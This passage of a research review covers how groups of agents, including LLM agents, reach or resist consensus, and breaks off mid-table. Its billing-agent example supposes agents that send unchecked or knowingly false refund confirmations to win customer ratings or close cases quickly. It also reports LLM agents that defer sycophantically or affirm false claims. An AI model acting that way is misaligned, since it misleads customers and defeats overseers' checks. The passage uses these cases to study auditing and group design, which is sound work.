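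So sparse links help when a small group has little data and two options that are hard to tell apart. Under those conditions, a mistake often does little harm. If one drug cures 50.1% of patients and the other 50%, choosing the wrong one means one fewer cure per thousand patients, which matters only if the choice will stand for a very long time. Sparse links are more valuable when the options differ noticeably but each agent can try them only a few times, which may well describe a small team of software agents choosing between two procedures.

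Rosenstock and colleagues also think that cutting links is an odd way to make up for a shortage of data. They prefer to make agents more stubborn or more exploratory, or to demand more evidence before anyone drops an option, because everyone can still use all the results. They re-examined a 2016 model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which eight agents usually choose the option with the best record so far but sometimes try the other one. When agents tried the other option 5% of the time, those in a cycle earned more than those in a complete graph. At 35%, those in the complete graph earned more, because once enough agents explore anyway, links mostly spread what they find. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

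They mention another exception, a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some deviant agents ignore the evidence and simply try to sway the others. In that model, better-connected groups did better.

### Keeping rival options alive for a while

The successful groups all have transient diversity, meaning that their members pursue different options long enough to test them properly, and then agree. Sparse links are one way to get this diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists others, including people's reluctance to change their habits and noise in what they tell each other, and argues that many known ways to improve teams work by widening the search or by slowing the spread of solutions.

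The history of research on stomach ulcers is a common illustration. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980 and received a Nobel Prize in 2005. Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows the bacterium, so a larger sample with the same stain would have been no better. His error therefore differs from the bad luck in Zollman's simulations. But the case does fit the second half of the argument, because so many people believed the study that few were left who might have tried a different stain.

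Diversity can also last too long. In a second model, from 2010, Zollman gave the agents very strong starting beliefs. The complete graph then did best, because their stubbornness already kept them from giving up early. On the cycle, where stubborn agents also saw few results, many groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds.

Agents left to themselves will probably explore too little. Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that whoever tries an option that looks worse risks a lower payoff, while everyone benefits from learning the result.

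### Searching among many solutions

Groups often have to find a good solution among thousands instead of comparing two. In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents looking for the best of about a million combinations of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five others, so a change that improved one combination could spoil another. Researchers call such problems rugged, because a map of the solutions, with better ones higher up, would have many separate hills. An agent that accepts only improvements climbs the nearest hill and stays there, even if there is a higher one elsewhere.

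In every round, each of Lazer and Friedman's agents copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise it tried changing one choice and kept the change if it helped. Groups whose members could all see each other improved faster at first, but groups arranged in a line ended up with better solutions. When everyone is visible, the best starting solution replaces nearly all the others almost at once. In a line, it spreads one place per round in each direction and takes at least 50 rounds to reach everyone. Meanwhile, the other agents keep improving their own solutions, one of which may end up better.

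In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with people. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 looked for oil on a hidden map and could see what their neighbours in the network had found. Networks that spread information quickly did better, even though the map had the features expected to favour slow ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to the players' decisions about when to copy or explore, which simulated agents with a fixed rule do not make. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists built statistical models, and the slower networks found better solutions in every one. Their participants switched only to better solutions, which is much closer to Lazer and Friedman's rule than what Mason and Watts's players did.

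The rule agents use for copying may explain a good part of the conflict. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared two rules in simulations. Slow networks performed better when agents copied the contact with the highest payoff, while fast networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. This may be because one agent's early success can spread quickly through a well-connected group under the first rule, but has to become common before it spreads under the second.

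Agents can also use their links for more than copying. In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), simulated groups whose members only copied one another often did worse than the same number of individuals working alone. When members mostly combined their different perspectives to find solutions none could have reached alone, well-connected groups did best. A designer who knows only the network's topology therefore can't tell whether adding links will help. In a survey, Zollman concludes more cautiously from the experiments that limiting information can sometimes help by encouraging people to try different things.

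### Why speed matters here and not under averaging

Zollman's results are compatible with Golub and Jackson's finding that speed and accuracy have no general relation. Under averaging, agents have all their evidence at the start, and the network determines only how much each signal counts. In a bandit problem, the network also affects which evidence the group collects. Zollman's four researchers stop testing the new treatment after two experiments if they share all their results, but continue if they don't. Fast agreement does harm there because once the researchers agree on the old treatment, they run no more experiments on the new one. Zollman's survey makes the same distinction between models in which information arrives on its own and models in which people have to search for it.

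A debate over a fixed question therefore tests this argument only if the debaters, whether people or language models, can look things up or try things out between rounds. The distinction does not explain every result, though. Zollman describes a 2015 experiment in which people only exchanged estimates, and those on a network with mostly local links were more accurate than those who heard from everyone. If people had averaged the estimates they heard, the complete network would have been at least as accurate.

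### Whether acting on a value can correct it

The argument carries over to values only if acting on a wrong value produces feedback that shows it is wrong. The bandit model assumes this kind of feedback, since it defines the better option as the one with the higher payoff. Zollman notes that his agents would behave the same way whether they wanted the true theory or merely the most effective one, and that true theories need not have higher payoffs.

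For the billing agents, the outcome depends on what counts as a payoff. If the payoff is the rating a customer gives a minute after the conversation, "confirm first, look it up later" may be the better option. The team would then be right that this practice earns better ratings, but it would not be doing what its developers wanted. Sparse links and patient testing would make the team more likely to adopt this deviation.

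Now suppose the company checks confirmations against the bank's records and counts each false one as a failure. Acting on the priority then produces evidence against it, and premature consensus becomes a danger. If the agents do the checking and all stop looking up refunds, nobody finds out how many confirmations are false, just as nobody learns about a drug that no doctor prescribes. One agent that still checks a sample of cases would keep producing evidence, and the company could arrange that without removing any links between agents.

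Some value deviations would survive even this. An agent may know that one confirmation in twenty is false and accept that rate in order to close cases quickly. Its prediction is correct, so no result will surprise it. Its developers expect the same rate but find it unacceptable, and further testing cannot settle that difference.

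## The view that selective listening splits a group into clusters

Most of the groups described so far end in agreement, whether on the truth or on an error, but many real groups never agree. Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (2002), quote the psychologist Robert Abelson, who noticed in 1964 that a very broad class of models always led to universal agreement. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a community with two camps. One possible answer is bounded confidence, an update rule under which agents heed only opinions close to their own. Even if every agent can see every other agent's opinion, the group can still settle into clusters that ignore each other.

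### Two rules for ignoring distant opinions

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, all agents update at once. Each moves to the plain average of the opinions that lie within a distance ε of its own, including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = average of xⱼ(t) over all j with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

This is DeGroot's averaging, except that the weights depend on the opinions. The matrix W has to be recalculated every round, so a diagram of who reads whom isn't enough to work out the influence weights. For example, suppose three agents start at 0, 0.3 and 0.4, with ε = 0.3. The agents at 0 and 0.4 cannot hear each other, but both hear the one at 0.3. All three reach 0.244 after two rounds, and the middle agent has 44% of the influence.

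Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues published a similar model in 2000, in which agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves towards the other by the same fraction of the gap, up to half. Otherwise neither moves. The two moves are equal and opposite, so the group's average opinion never changes, whereas in the Hegselmann–Krause model it can, as in the example, where it rose from 0.233 to 0.244.

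*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), which surveys the proofs, reports that both models always settle when all agents share one ε. The Hegselmann–Krause model settles after a finite number of rounds, while the Deffuant model usually only approaches its final state. In the end, any two agents either hold the same opinion or are more than ε apart. Nothing else can last under Hegselmann–Krause, because if two different opinions were within ε of each other, the lowest agent able to hear a higher one would move up. Simulations also settled when agents had different values of ε, but Lorenz knew of no proof for that case.

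How many clusters form depends mainly on ε. Zheng and Porter (2026), in *Drift Behavior in a Bounded-Confidence Opinion Model with Media Influence*, give an approximation for the Deffuant model which, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes to

number of clusters ≈ 1/(2ε), rounded down

Each cluster draws in roughly the agents within ε on either side of it, so it covers about 2ε of the scale. There should therefore be one cluster when ε is above 0.25, two when it is between about 0.17 and 0.25, and more below that. This approximation assumes that the starting opinions are spread evenly over the scale, and it can be badly wrong when they are not.

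### Six agents and a gap

Suppose six agents start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule.

| Round | Opinions with ε = 0.3 | Opinions with ε = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.275, 0.725, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 2 | No change | 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 |
| 3 | No change | 0.5 for all six |

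With ε = 0.3, the group splits permanently after one round, although the approximation predicts a single cluster. Nobody starts with an opinion between 0.2 and 0.8, so nobody can pass opinions across the gap.

With ε = 0.65, only the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 can hear anyone on the other side at first. They move inwards, close enough for the rest to hear them, and two rounds later all six agents agree on the middle value. Without those two agents, the other four would settle at 0.05 and 0.95 at the same ε. Whether a divided group reunites can therefore depend on a few moderates.

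### A split that the average hides

The numbers in the table could stand for the weight an agent puts on candour over tact, where an agent at 0 always softens bad news and an agent at 1 never does. The developers might want a value of 0.5. Both groups average exactly 0.5 in every round, but no agent in the divided group holds that value. There, a customer with a rejected claim gets either an evasive answer or a blunt one, depending on which agent picks up the case. An auditor who checked only the average would pass both groups, so auditors need to check the spread too.

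Bounded confidence also limits a single deviant agent's influence. The agent can shift a group that otherwise agrees only if its opinion is within ε of theirs. Suppose five agents are at 0.5 and ε = 0.3. If a sixth joins at 0.7, all six converge to 0.533. If it joins at 0.9 instead, it neither influences the others nor is influenced by them, so it stays at 0.9 and they stay at 0.5.

Unequal openness can make the outcome worse. If an agent with ε = 0.5 starts with an opinion of 0.5 and one with ε = 0.1 starts at 1.0, the open-minded agent moves halfway to the other in each round. The closed-minded agent doesn't move until their opinions are within 0.1 of each other, and both settle at about 0.97. Lorenz notes that a whole population can drift towards an extreme when agents differ in ε.

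Zheng and Porter found another cause of drift. They added two sources with fixed, opposite opinions to the Deffuant model, and made each agent more likely to consult the source on its own side. In their simulations, a large cluster could drift towards one of the sources, because agents in a cluster slightly off centre consult the nearer source more often.

### Language-model agents that converge from opposite ends

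In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), Cau, Pansanella and colleagues had 140 agents debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose it because it has no scientific answer for a model to fall back on. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In each encounter, one agent argued for its view and the other said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The listener's opinion then moved one step or stayed the same. The agents ran on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, both very small by the standards of late 2026.

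In some runs, about half of the agents started at each extreme, with none in between. Under bounded confidence, with any ε smaller than the whole scale, the agents in such a group would never change their opinions. These agents instead converged on agreement with the statement, whether it said that the ship was the same or completely different.

The Mistral agents rejected many arguments, but not because the speaker's opinion was far from their own. In runs with evenly spread starting opinions, they were more likely to accept an argument the more strongly the speaker agreed with the statement, almost regardless of their own view. The Llama agents accepted nearly every argument. The first version of the study attributed this to agreeableness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with whoever is speaking. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella,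 2025), describes a selective process that shows "neither bounded confidence nor indiscriminate agreement".

When all the agents started out opposed to the statement, most of them strongly, Llama agents did not converge on agreeing with it. Mistral agents did, which they can only have done by moving away from their peers' opinions. Neither bounded-confidence model allows such a move.

### Conditions under which the agents stayed apart

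Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, repeated the debate with 100 agents on networks with adjustable homophily, the tendency of agents to have links with others who share their view. In an evenly split population, agents running on Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreement on every network except the most segregated, where several opinions remained. When only 10% of the Llama agents initially agreed, the population drifted to the agreeing side only if links ran mainly between the camps. With more links inside the camps, most agents stayed on the disagreeing side.

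Agents running on Gemma 3 4B hardly changed their opinions. On every network, a population that started half for and half against was still half and half after 100 rounds. Bounded confidence predicts a lasting split like this, but the cause here seems to be different. When Cau and colleagues also told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, many Gemma agents on mixed networks switched from one extreme to the other, so they could evidently take distant opinions into account once they knew how many neighbours held them.

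In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the agents' personalities instead. Each simulation had 100 agents discuss topics such as gun control on a small social network, with personality traits written into their prompts. Most of the runs used Llama 3.1 8B. In one typical run with highly agreeable agents, the population ended up split 98 to 2 on gun control. With highly neurotic agents, it ended up split 51 to 49, in two lasting camps.

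The agreeable agents replied to opponents less often than agents with average personalities did. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to an agent on the other side of an issue, compared with 72 of 435 for the average agents. Both groups had plenty of opponents to reply to. So agents can avoid arguing across a divide and still converge, presumably because they keep reading posts they don't answer. The platform's feed favoured posts by like-minded agents, but removing that preference left the direction of 33 of the 36 measured effects unchanged.

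However, the split into two camps depended on the topic and the model. Neurotic agents divided on five topics but converged on immigration. High neuroticism increased the spread of opinions in Llama, barely increased it in Qwen2.5-14B and greatly reduced it in Qwen2.5-7B.

### When agents may choose whom to hear

Bounded confidence describes agents that pick their own sources, but none of these studies asked agents to do so. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) did, using more recent models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, they answered a six-item questionnaire that placed them on a scale from −1 to 1. In one condition, each agent named the peers it took seriously, judging only by what they had written, and then heard only from those peers.

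GPT-4.1 agents chose peers with opinions similar to their own. The peers they dropped were on average 0.49 further from them in opinion than the ones they kept, and the standard deviation of final opinions was 0.44, compared with 0.34 when every agent heard all the others. Claude Sonnet 5 agents also preferred like-minded peers, though less strongly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agents chose peers almost regardless of how close their opinions were, and their opinions converged whether they chose their peers or heard everyone.

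When all the agents started out neutral, no split appeared with any model. Selective listening preserved an existing division but did not create one. In the theory, by contrast, an evenly spread population can split into clusters.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also fitted several classical models to the discussions in which every agent heard all the others. Bounded confidence was never the best fit, and for three of the six language models the best was the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, in which agents keep some weight on their starting opinion however far away the others are. Under that rule, members of a divided group still influence one another, so a deviant agent that seems isolated may be influencing the rest.

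Populations that mix different language models may behave more like the bounded confidence model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents in such groups mostly influenced others with similar opinions. Agents at the extremes were selective, and models with intermediate views, such as Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large, mediated between them, much as the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 do in the example.

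### Agreeable models or flimsy stances

Developers train models to be agreeable, so perhaps the agents often converged because they rarely ignore opinions far from their own. Or perhaps the experiments could not have found entrenched opinions, because each agent's stance came only from a sentence in its prompt.

Some of the convergence happens even when agents don't talk to each other. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran a control in which agents answered the questionnaire 20 times with no discussion. The spread among Claude Opus 5 agents with mild personas still fell from 0.47 to 0.14, and adding discussion made almost no difference.

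A better test used committed personas, such as a climate scientist convinced that subsidies are a moral necessity. Five agents strongly favoured subsidies and five strongly opposed them. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side.

| Model | Final spread without discussion | Final spread with discussion | Agents still on their side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
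| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

The last two rows are good evidence for agreeableness, since these agents kept their positions when alone but shifted when with other agents. The first two rows count against agreeableness as a general trait of language models, and against the idea that a stance assigned by prompt always collapses. However, each model had only three to five runs, and none of the strongest models of late 2026 were tested.

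The objection about prompts is stronger for the Ship of Theseus debates, where the prompt described an agent only by its current opinion. Once an agent had moved a step, its next prompt presented the new opinion as its own, so nothing drew it back toward the old one. One of the three possible replies was also worded "'IGNORE' your original opinion", which is nearly the opposite of ignoring a distant peer. The electric-car agents kept the same persona throughout, which may partly explain why some of them held out, though GPT-4.1 may also just be better at staying in character.

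None of these experiments trained agents to hold a stance. A priority that the billing agent picked up from a note in shared memory might well fade in discussion like an assigned stance, but one instilled by training might not. Researchers could test this by training half of a group towards candour and half towards tact before letting them talk. If the two halves continued to disagree, researchers would still have to vary how far apart the trained stances were, because agents with bounded confidence would yield to a peer who differed only slightly, while stubborn agents would not.

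## The view that each agent's own leanings decide the outcome

The Ship of Theseus groups converged on agreeing with either version of the statement, probably because the agents leaned that way. Agents with leanings can end up with a belief that none of them held at the start. DeGroot's agents have no leanings, so if they all start at 0.3, they stay at 0.3.

### A forecast with the right speed and the wrong destination

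*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* tested the DeGroot model's predictions of how fast a group will agree and what it will agree on. Twenty agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed a subject such as Bitcoin or veganism for 80 rounds. Prompts set the weights in the DeGroot model, and another language model scored each message from 0 (against) to 1 (for). The agents typically converged, and their disagreement halved about as fast as the theory predicts, every ln 2 / (−ln |λ|) rounds, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix W. With λ = 0.8, that is about every three rounds.

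DeGroot's formula was no better than guessing at predicting which opinion the groups converged on. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, it was right 32% of the time. In a further 150 runs, they started each group with a large majority on one side. Groups that began in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism, opinion tended to shift towards support instead.

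A small change to DeGroot's rule would produce both results. Suppose that each agent averages as before and then moves a fraction κ of the way to a point b that the model favours:

x(t+1) = (1 − κ) W x(t) + κb

The group then ends at b wherever it starts. If κ is 5% and λ is 0.8, disagreement halves every 2.5 rounds instead of every 3.1, a difference an observer could easily miss. But after 80 rounds, the group has moved 98% of the way from DeGroot's predicted consensus to b.

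The agents may also have ignored the weights in their prompts, which would make the forecast wrong. But wrong weights alone can't easily explain why the pull depended on the subject.

### Measuring the update rule on one agent

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how single agents update, using eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 45 test claims were 15 truths, 15 popular myths such as "Bats are blind", and 15 open questions. In each test, a short chat, Dhayalkar wrote the model's first answer, which gave its confidence in a claim as, say, 35%. Dhayalkar then told the model that another participant's estimate was, say, 80%, and asked it for a new two-digit percentage.

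Dhayalkar measured a model's credence, or degree of belief, by averaging all the numbers it might write, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids the noise of sampling a single number. A model with a 60% chance of writing 80 and a 40% chance of writing 30 has a credence of about 0.6. Each model went through 8,820 exchanges, covering every combination of seven starting confidences, seven peer estimates, four wordings and 45 claims. Adding 315 controls per model, in which the agent reconsidered without hearing from anyone, brings the total across all models to 73,080.

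Dhayalkar tested three assumptions of classical consensus theory:

- *Convexity*: an agent's new opinion lies between the opinions it has just seen. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new opinions fell outside that range. Many of these only followed the direction the model took in the controls, and without them the figures are 4% to 38%.
- *Conservation*: when two agents influence each other equally, their average opinion stays the same. It moved by an average of 0.07 to 0.25 per exchange.
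- *Content independence*: an agent's weight depends on who is speaking and not on the phrasing. For most models, the same number had a different effect when the peer sounded certain or unsure.

Agents also moved away from the peer's opinion in 5% to 24% of the exchanges with a large disagreement. Dhayalkar calls this active repulsion and notes that no set of non-negative weights can reproduce it. Bounded confidence can't either, because it only changes which opinions an agent averages. But some of these moves may not be reactions to the peer. A model that has supposedly put 35% on "Bats are blind" may drop to 5% after being shown a peer's 80%, simply because its own leaning is towards the correct answer, that bats can see.

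### How a small drift compounds

If each exchange raises a group's average credence by b, then after T exchanges it is

m(T) = min{1, m(0) + Tb}

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the drift b was 0.096 per exchange on false claims. If the drift stayed constant, a group that started at 0.30, thinking a myth probably false, would reach 0.59 after three exchanges and 0.97 after seven. With a drift of 0.01, the group would take 70 exchanges to reach 1. In practice the drift weakens as credence approaches 1, and simulated groups with this model's update rule levelled off at about 0.9.

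| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | What most simulated groups concluded about false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believed them |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Rejected them |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believed them |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believed them |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Rejected them |
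| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Rejected them |
| Mistral 7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Rejected them |

The two smallest models' belief in truths and myths drifted up about equally, so they were agreeing with claims whether or not they were true. Size alone doesn't explain the other models' results, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen groups believed myths that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen groups rejected.

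Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B don't fit the formula. Their average drift on false claims was slightly negative, yet their groups came to believe such claims. One possible reason is that Dhayalkar averaged the drift over all 15 myths but tested groups on only two of them. Another is that a model's drift can depend on its current credence. Suppose a model drifts up by 0.04 whenever its credence is below 0.75 and down by 0.20 whenever it is above. The drift averages −0.02 over the whole scale, yet every group settles near 0.75. Predicting where a group will settle therefore requires knowing where the drift changes sign.

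### Twelve real agents and ten thousand simulated ones

Dhayalkar ran 640 groups of 12 language-model agents for eight rounds each. Switching models changed the final credence far more than rewiring the network did. On the two false claims, the average final credence was 0.79 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.47 for Mistral, 0.35 for Gemma 2 and 0.14 for Llama. The gap between the highest and lowest opinion never widens when agents average their opinions, but here it widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, depending on the model.

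The groups of 10,000 were simulated without language models. Each agent took its next opinion from a table of the measured exchanges, interpolating between entries. This rule predicted the real agents' next opinions better than DeGroot's rule, which made errors 1.3 to 4 times as large. However, the simulations applied the rule for 30 rounds, and the real groups tested it for only eight.

In these simulations, groups using either of the two smallest models' rules ended at the same average credence whether they started at 0.3 or 0.7. Phrasing also affected the outcome with the Qwen2.5-7B rule, where the average final credence was 0.76 when agents stated plain estimates and 0.48 when they claimed to be certain.

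Dhayalkar also fixed up to 10% of the agents at 95% confidence in the claim, whatever they heard. In DeGroot's model, such agents would eventually win everyone over, but here they moved the final average by at most 0.15. If priorities worked the same way, a billing agent that puts the task first could do little to sway colleagues who lean towards honesty. It would also be hard for an honest agent to influence colleagues who lean towards quick confirmations.

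Dhayalkar concludes that the stubborn agents fragment the group, because far fewer runs ended in consensus. Much of that drop may result from how consensus was defined. A run counted as consensus only if the standard deviation of opinions was below 0.12. If 10% of agents are fixed at 0.95 and everyone else agrees exactly on 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.165, so the run doesn't count.

### Predicting a group from one agent's threshold

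Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, also started from a single agent but used a simpler rule. An agent reads some messages and says whether a claim is true. The log-odds that it answers correctly are

h + β₁ × (messages for the correct side) + β₂ × (messages for the wrong side)

Converting log-odds back into a probability gives an S-shaped logistic curve. Here h is the log-odds of a correct answer before the agent has read anything. Fukushima describes h as a threshold set by the claim's wording. Messages for the wrong side must outweigh it before the agent becomes more likely to answer wrongly than correctly.

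Fukushima estimated these numbers by asking Llama 3.1 8B a total of 31,824 questions about 17 climate claims. Each message had less effect when there were more of them. A single message for the correct side added 2.11 to the log-odds, and one for the wrong side subtracted 1.53. When there were eight messages, each one for the correct side added 0.31 and each one for the wrong side subtracted 0.51.

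The rule also gives the expected share of correct agents in the next round, based on the share in the current round. Often there are two stable outcomes, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, with a tipping point between them. If agents read fewer messages, their peers' combined influence weakens and h matters more. Fukushima calculated that if agents in a group of 32 read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average, the mostly wrong outcome would disappear, and even a group with a small correct minority would end up mostly right. He recorded this prediction before running any groups.

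In 1,414 runs of eight rounds each, the correct side never won more than half the time from any starting point. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right, it won only 28% to 45% of runs. When few agents started out right, reading fewer others helped somewhat. The outcome was wrong in 98% of runs when agents read roughly ten others and in 75% when they read fewer than four.

The main cause was the threshold. It averaged 0.94 across the 17 claims Fukushima had used for the measurements, but ranged from only 0.16 to 0.55 across the four claims the groups discussed. If an agent reads four messages for each side, their combined effect is 4 × (0.31 − 0.51), or −0.8, because the wrong side's messages were more persuasive. That is enough to overcome a threshold of 0.55 but not one of 0.94. When Fukushima used each claim's own threshold and changed nothing else, the rule reproduced the outcomes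 fairly well.

The prediction was also for groups that talk forever. Over eight rounds, the original rule predicts that wrong outcomes remain common unless agents read about five others or fewer. The limited number of rounds can't explain the failures among agents who read fewer than four others, because the rule predicted almost no wrong outcomes for them.

### Agreeing with whatever the claim asserts

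The four claims were false, so the agents should have denied them. To find out whether the agents favoured falsehoods or affirmations, Fukushima rewrote each claim to say the opposite. The groups affirmed the reversed claims too, and 98% to 100% of the agents were now right, compared with 0% to 43% before. On three claims that were true as originally written, groups moved to the correct side even when only an eighth of the agents started there, so an experiment with only true claims would have made the same agents seem to favour the truth.

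Two other models did not show this bias. Groups of Qwen3 8B agents sometimes settled on denying a true claim. Measurements on single Qwen3 8B agents correctly predicted which outcomes were possible in 15 of 16 conditions, and the predicted tipping points were off by 0.04 on average. Messages that affirmed a claim were 1.03 times as persuasive to Llama 3.3 70B as messages that denied it, compared with 1.94 times for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same claims. The 95% interval for the larger model runs from 0.66 to 1.64, so a moderate bias remains possible. Fukushima tested the larger model only as a single agent. It also belongs to a later generation of Llama, so size may not explain the difference.

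### Talk that improved mathematics and moved politics

Agents' own leanings can also lead a group to the truth. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran over 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. The agents either chose between two answers to competition mathematics problems or said whether they agreed with political statements. The main runs used GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. With all four models, more groups switched from a wrong majority to a right one on mathematics than from a right one to a wrong one.

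On politics, three of the four models moved to the right. The share of groups with a right-leaning majority rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama's share hardly changed, but on the mathematics problems Llama leaned toward answers in one position, although the correct answer was equally often in either. The share of its answers in the other position fell from 39% to 16% as the agents talked.

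El and colleagues describe the groups with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down. Its neighbours pull it into line, an outside field tilts it one way, and heat makes it flip at random. For agents, the probability of choosing the first option is

P = σ(β Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ + gᵢ)

Here σ is the logistic function and sⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on neighbour j's opinion. The link Jᵢⱼ is +1 if the prompt describes agent i as tending to agree with j, −1 if it describes agent i as tending to disagree with j, and 0 if the two don't communicate. The last term, gᵢ, is agent i's leaning on the question.

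The model worked much better after El and colleagues gave friendly and unfriendly links separate strengths. On mathematics, GPT-4o-mini gave a friendly neighbour a weight of 3.03 and an unfriendly one 0.18. Because the unfriendly weight is still positive, agents moved slightly towards peers they supposedly disagreed with, which helps explain why groups seldom stayed divided. The fitted groups were also below their critical temperature, meaning neighbours' pull was strong enough, relative to the randomness, for weak initial opinions to harden.

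This rule predicted the agents' next opinions on new questions with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where always copying the current opinion scores 50%. It was about as accurate on groups of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A version with leanings but no neighbours scored close to 50% for three of the four original models. This seems to count against the idea that leanings decide the outcome, but the low scores may only mean that leanings are hard to predict from a question's text. That version estimated the leaning on each new mathematics problem from three numbers summarising its text, after training on only 20 problems. Difficulty predicting leanings would also fit Fukushima's finding that thresholds did not carry over between claims.

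### Why correct agents looked more persuasive

El and colleagues attribute the improvement on mathematics to the greater influence of agents who hold the correct answer. In their fitted model, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 1.16 to 1.71 times as much influence as one with the wrong answer.

Fukushima reanalysed their data and found no clear sign of this extra pull. The new estimates ranged from 0.90 to 1.18, and all four 95% intervals included 1. The interval for GPT-4o-mini barely included it (0.996 to 1.114), so a small effect is still possible.

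The difficulty of a question can make it look as if agents persuade each other. On an easy question, most agents start out right, and those who start out wrong are likely to correct themselves anyway. Their neighbours are usually right when this happens, so the neighbours seem to have persuaded them. Differences between questions accounted for between 50% and 99.5% of the variation in how many agents started out right.

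The same data contain examples of leanings affecting the outcome. On one easy question, groups in which only 15% of the agents started out right reached the correct answer in all 32 runs. Groups that started about 40% right almost always reached the correct answer on some questions and almost always reached a wrong one on others. The reanalysis suggests that talk improved accuracy mostly because of what the agents were already inclined to answer.

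### Debates that leave expected accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue that debate by itself neither helps nor hurts on average. They tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks and compared debate with a simple majority vote on the agents' first answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On two benchmarks, a vote among agents using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also did at least as well as any debate.

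Their explanation is a theorem about agents who treat each answer they read as one more vote. Suppose an agent's belief rests on α units of evidence, of which a share p supports the correct answer. It reads n answers, each of which has the same probability p of being correct, and adds one unit for each. Its expected new belief is

(αp + np) / (α + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Any one debate may move towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many debates stays the same. Consistent with this, the individual agents' average accuracy was nearly flat from round to round.

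The theorem also suggests why voting before a debate can be better than voting after it. Five independent agents who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they first debate until they all agree, each is still right 60% of the time, and so is the group. On simple arithmetic, the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before any debate, 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. A single agent scored 81%, so debate must have made the agents worse at this task. The theorem doesn't explain that decline.

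This rule, like DeGroot's, gives agents no leaning. Choi and colleagues added one by never letting an agent abandon a correct answer, and average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, but this method requires an answer key. Two practical substitutes favoured the previous round's majority answer. Both improved on ordinary debate, but neither ever beat the vote.

### The same model with different leanings

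These studies reach conflicting conclusions even about a single model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Study | What the agents discussed | What the Llama groups did |
|---|---|---|
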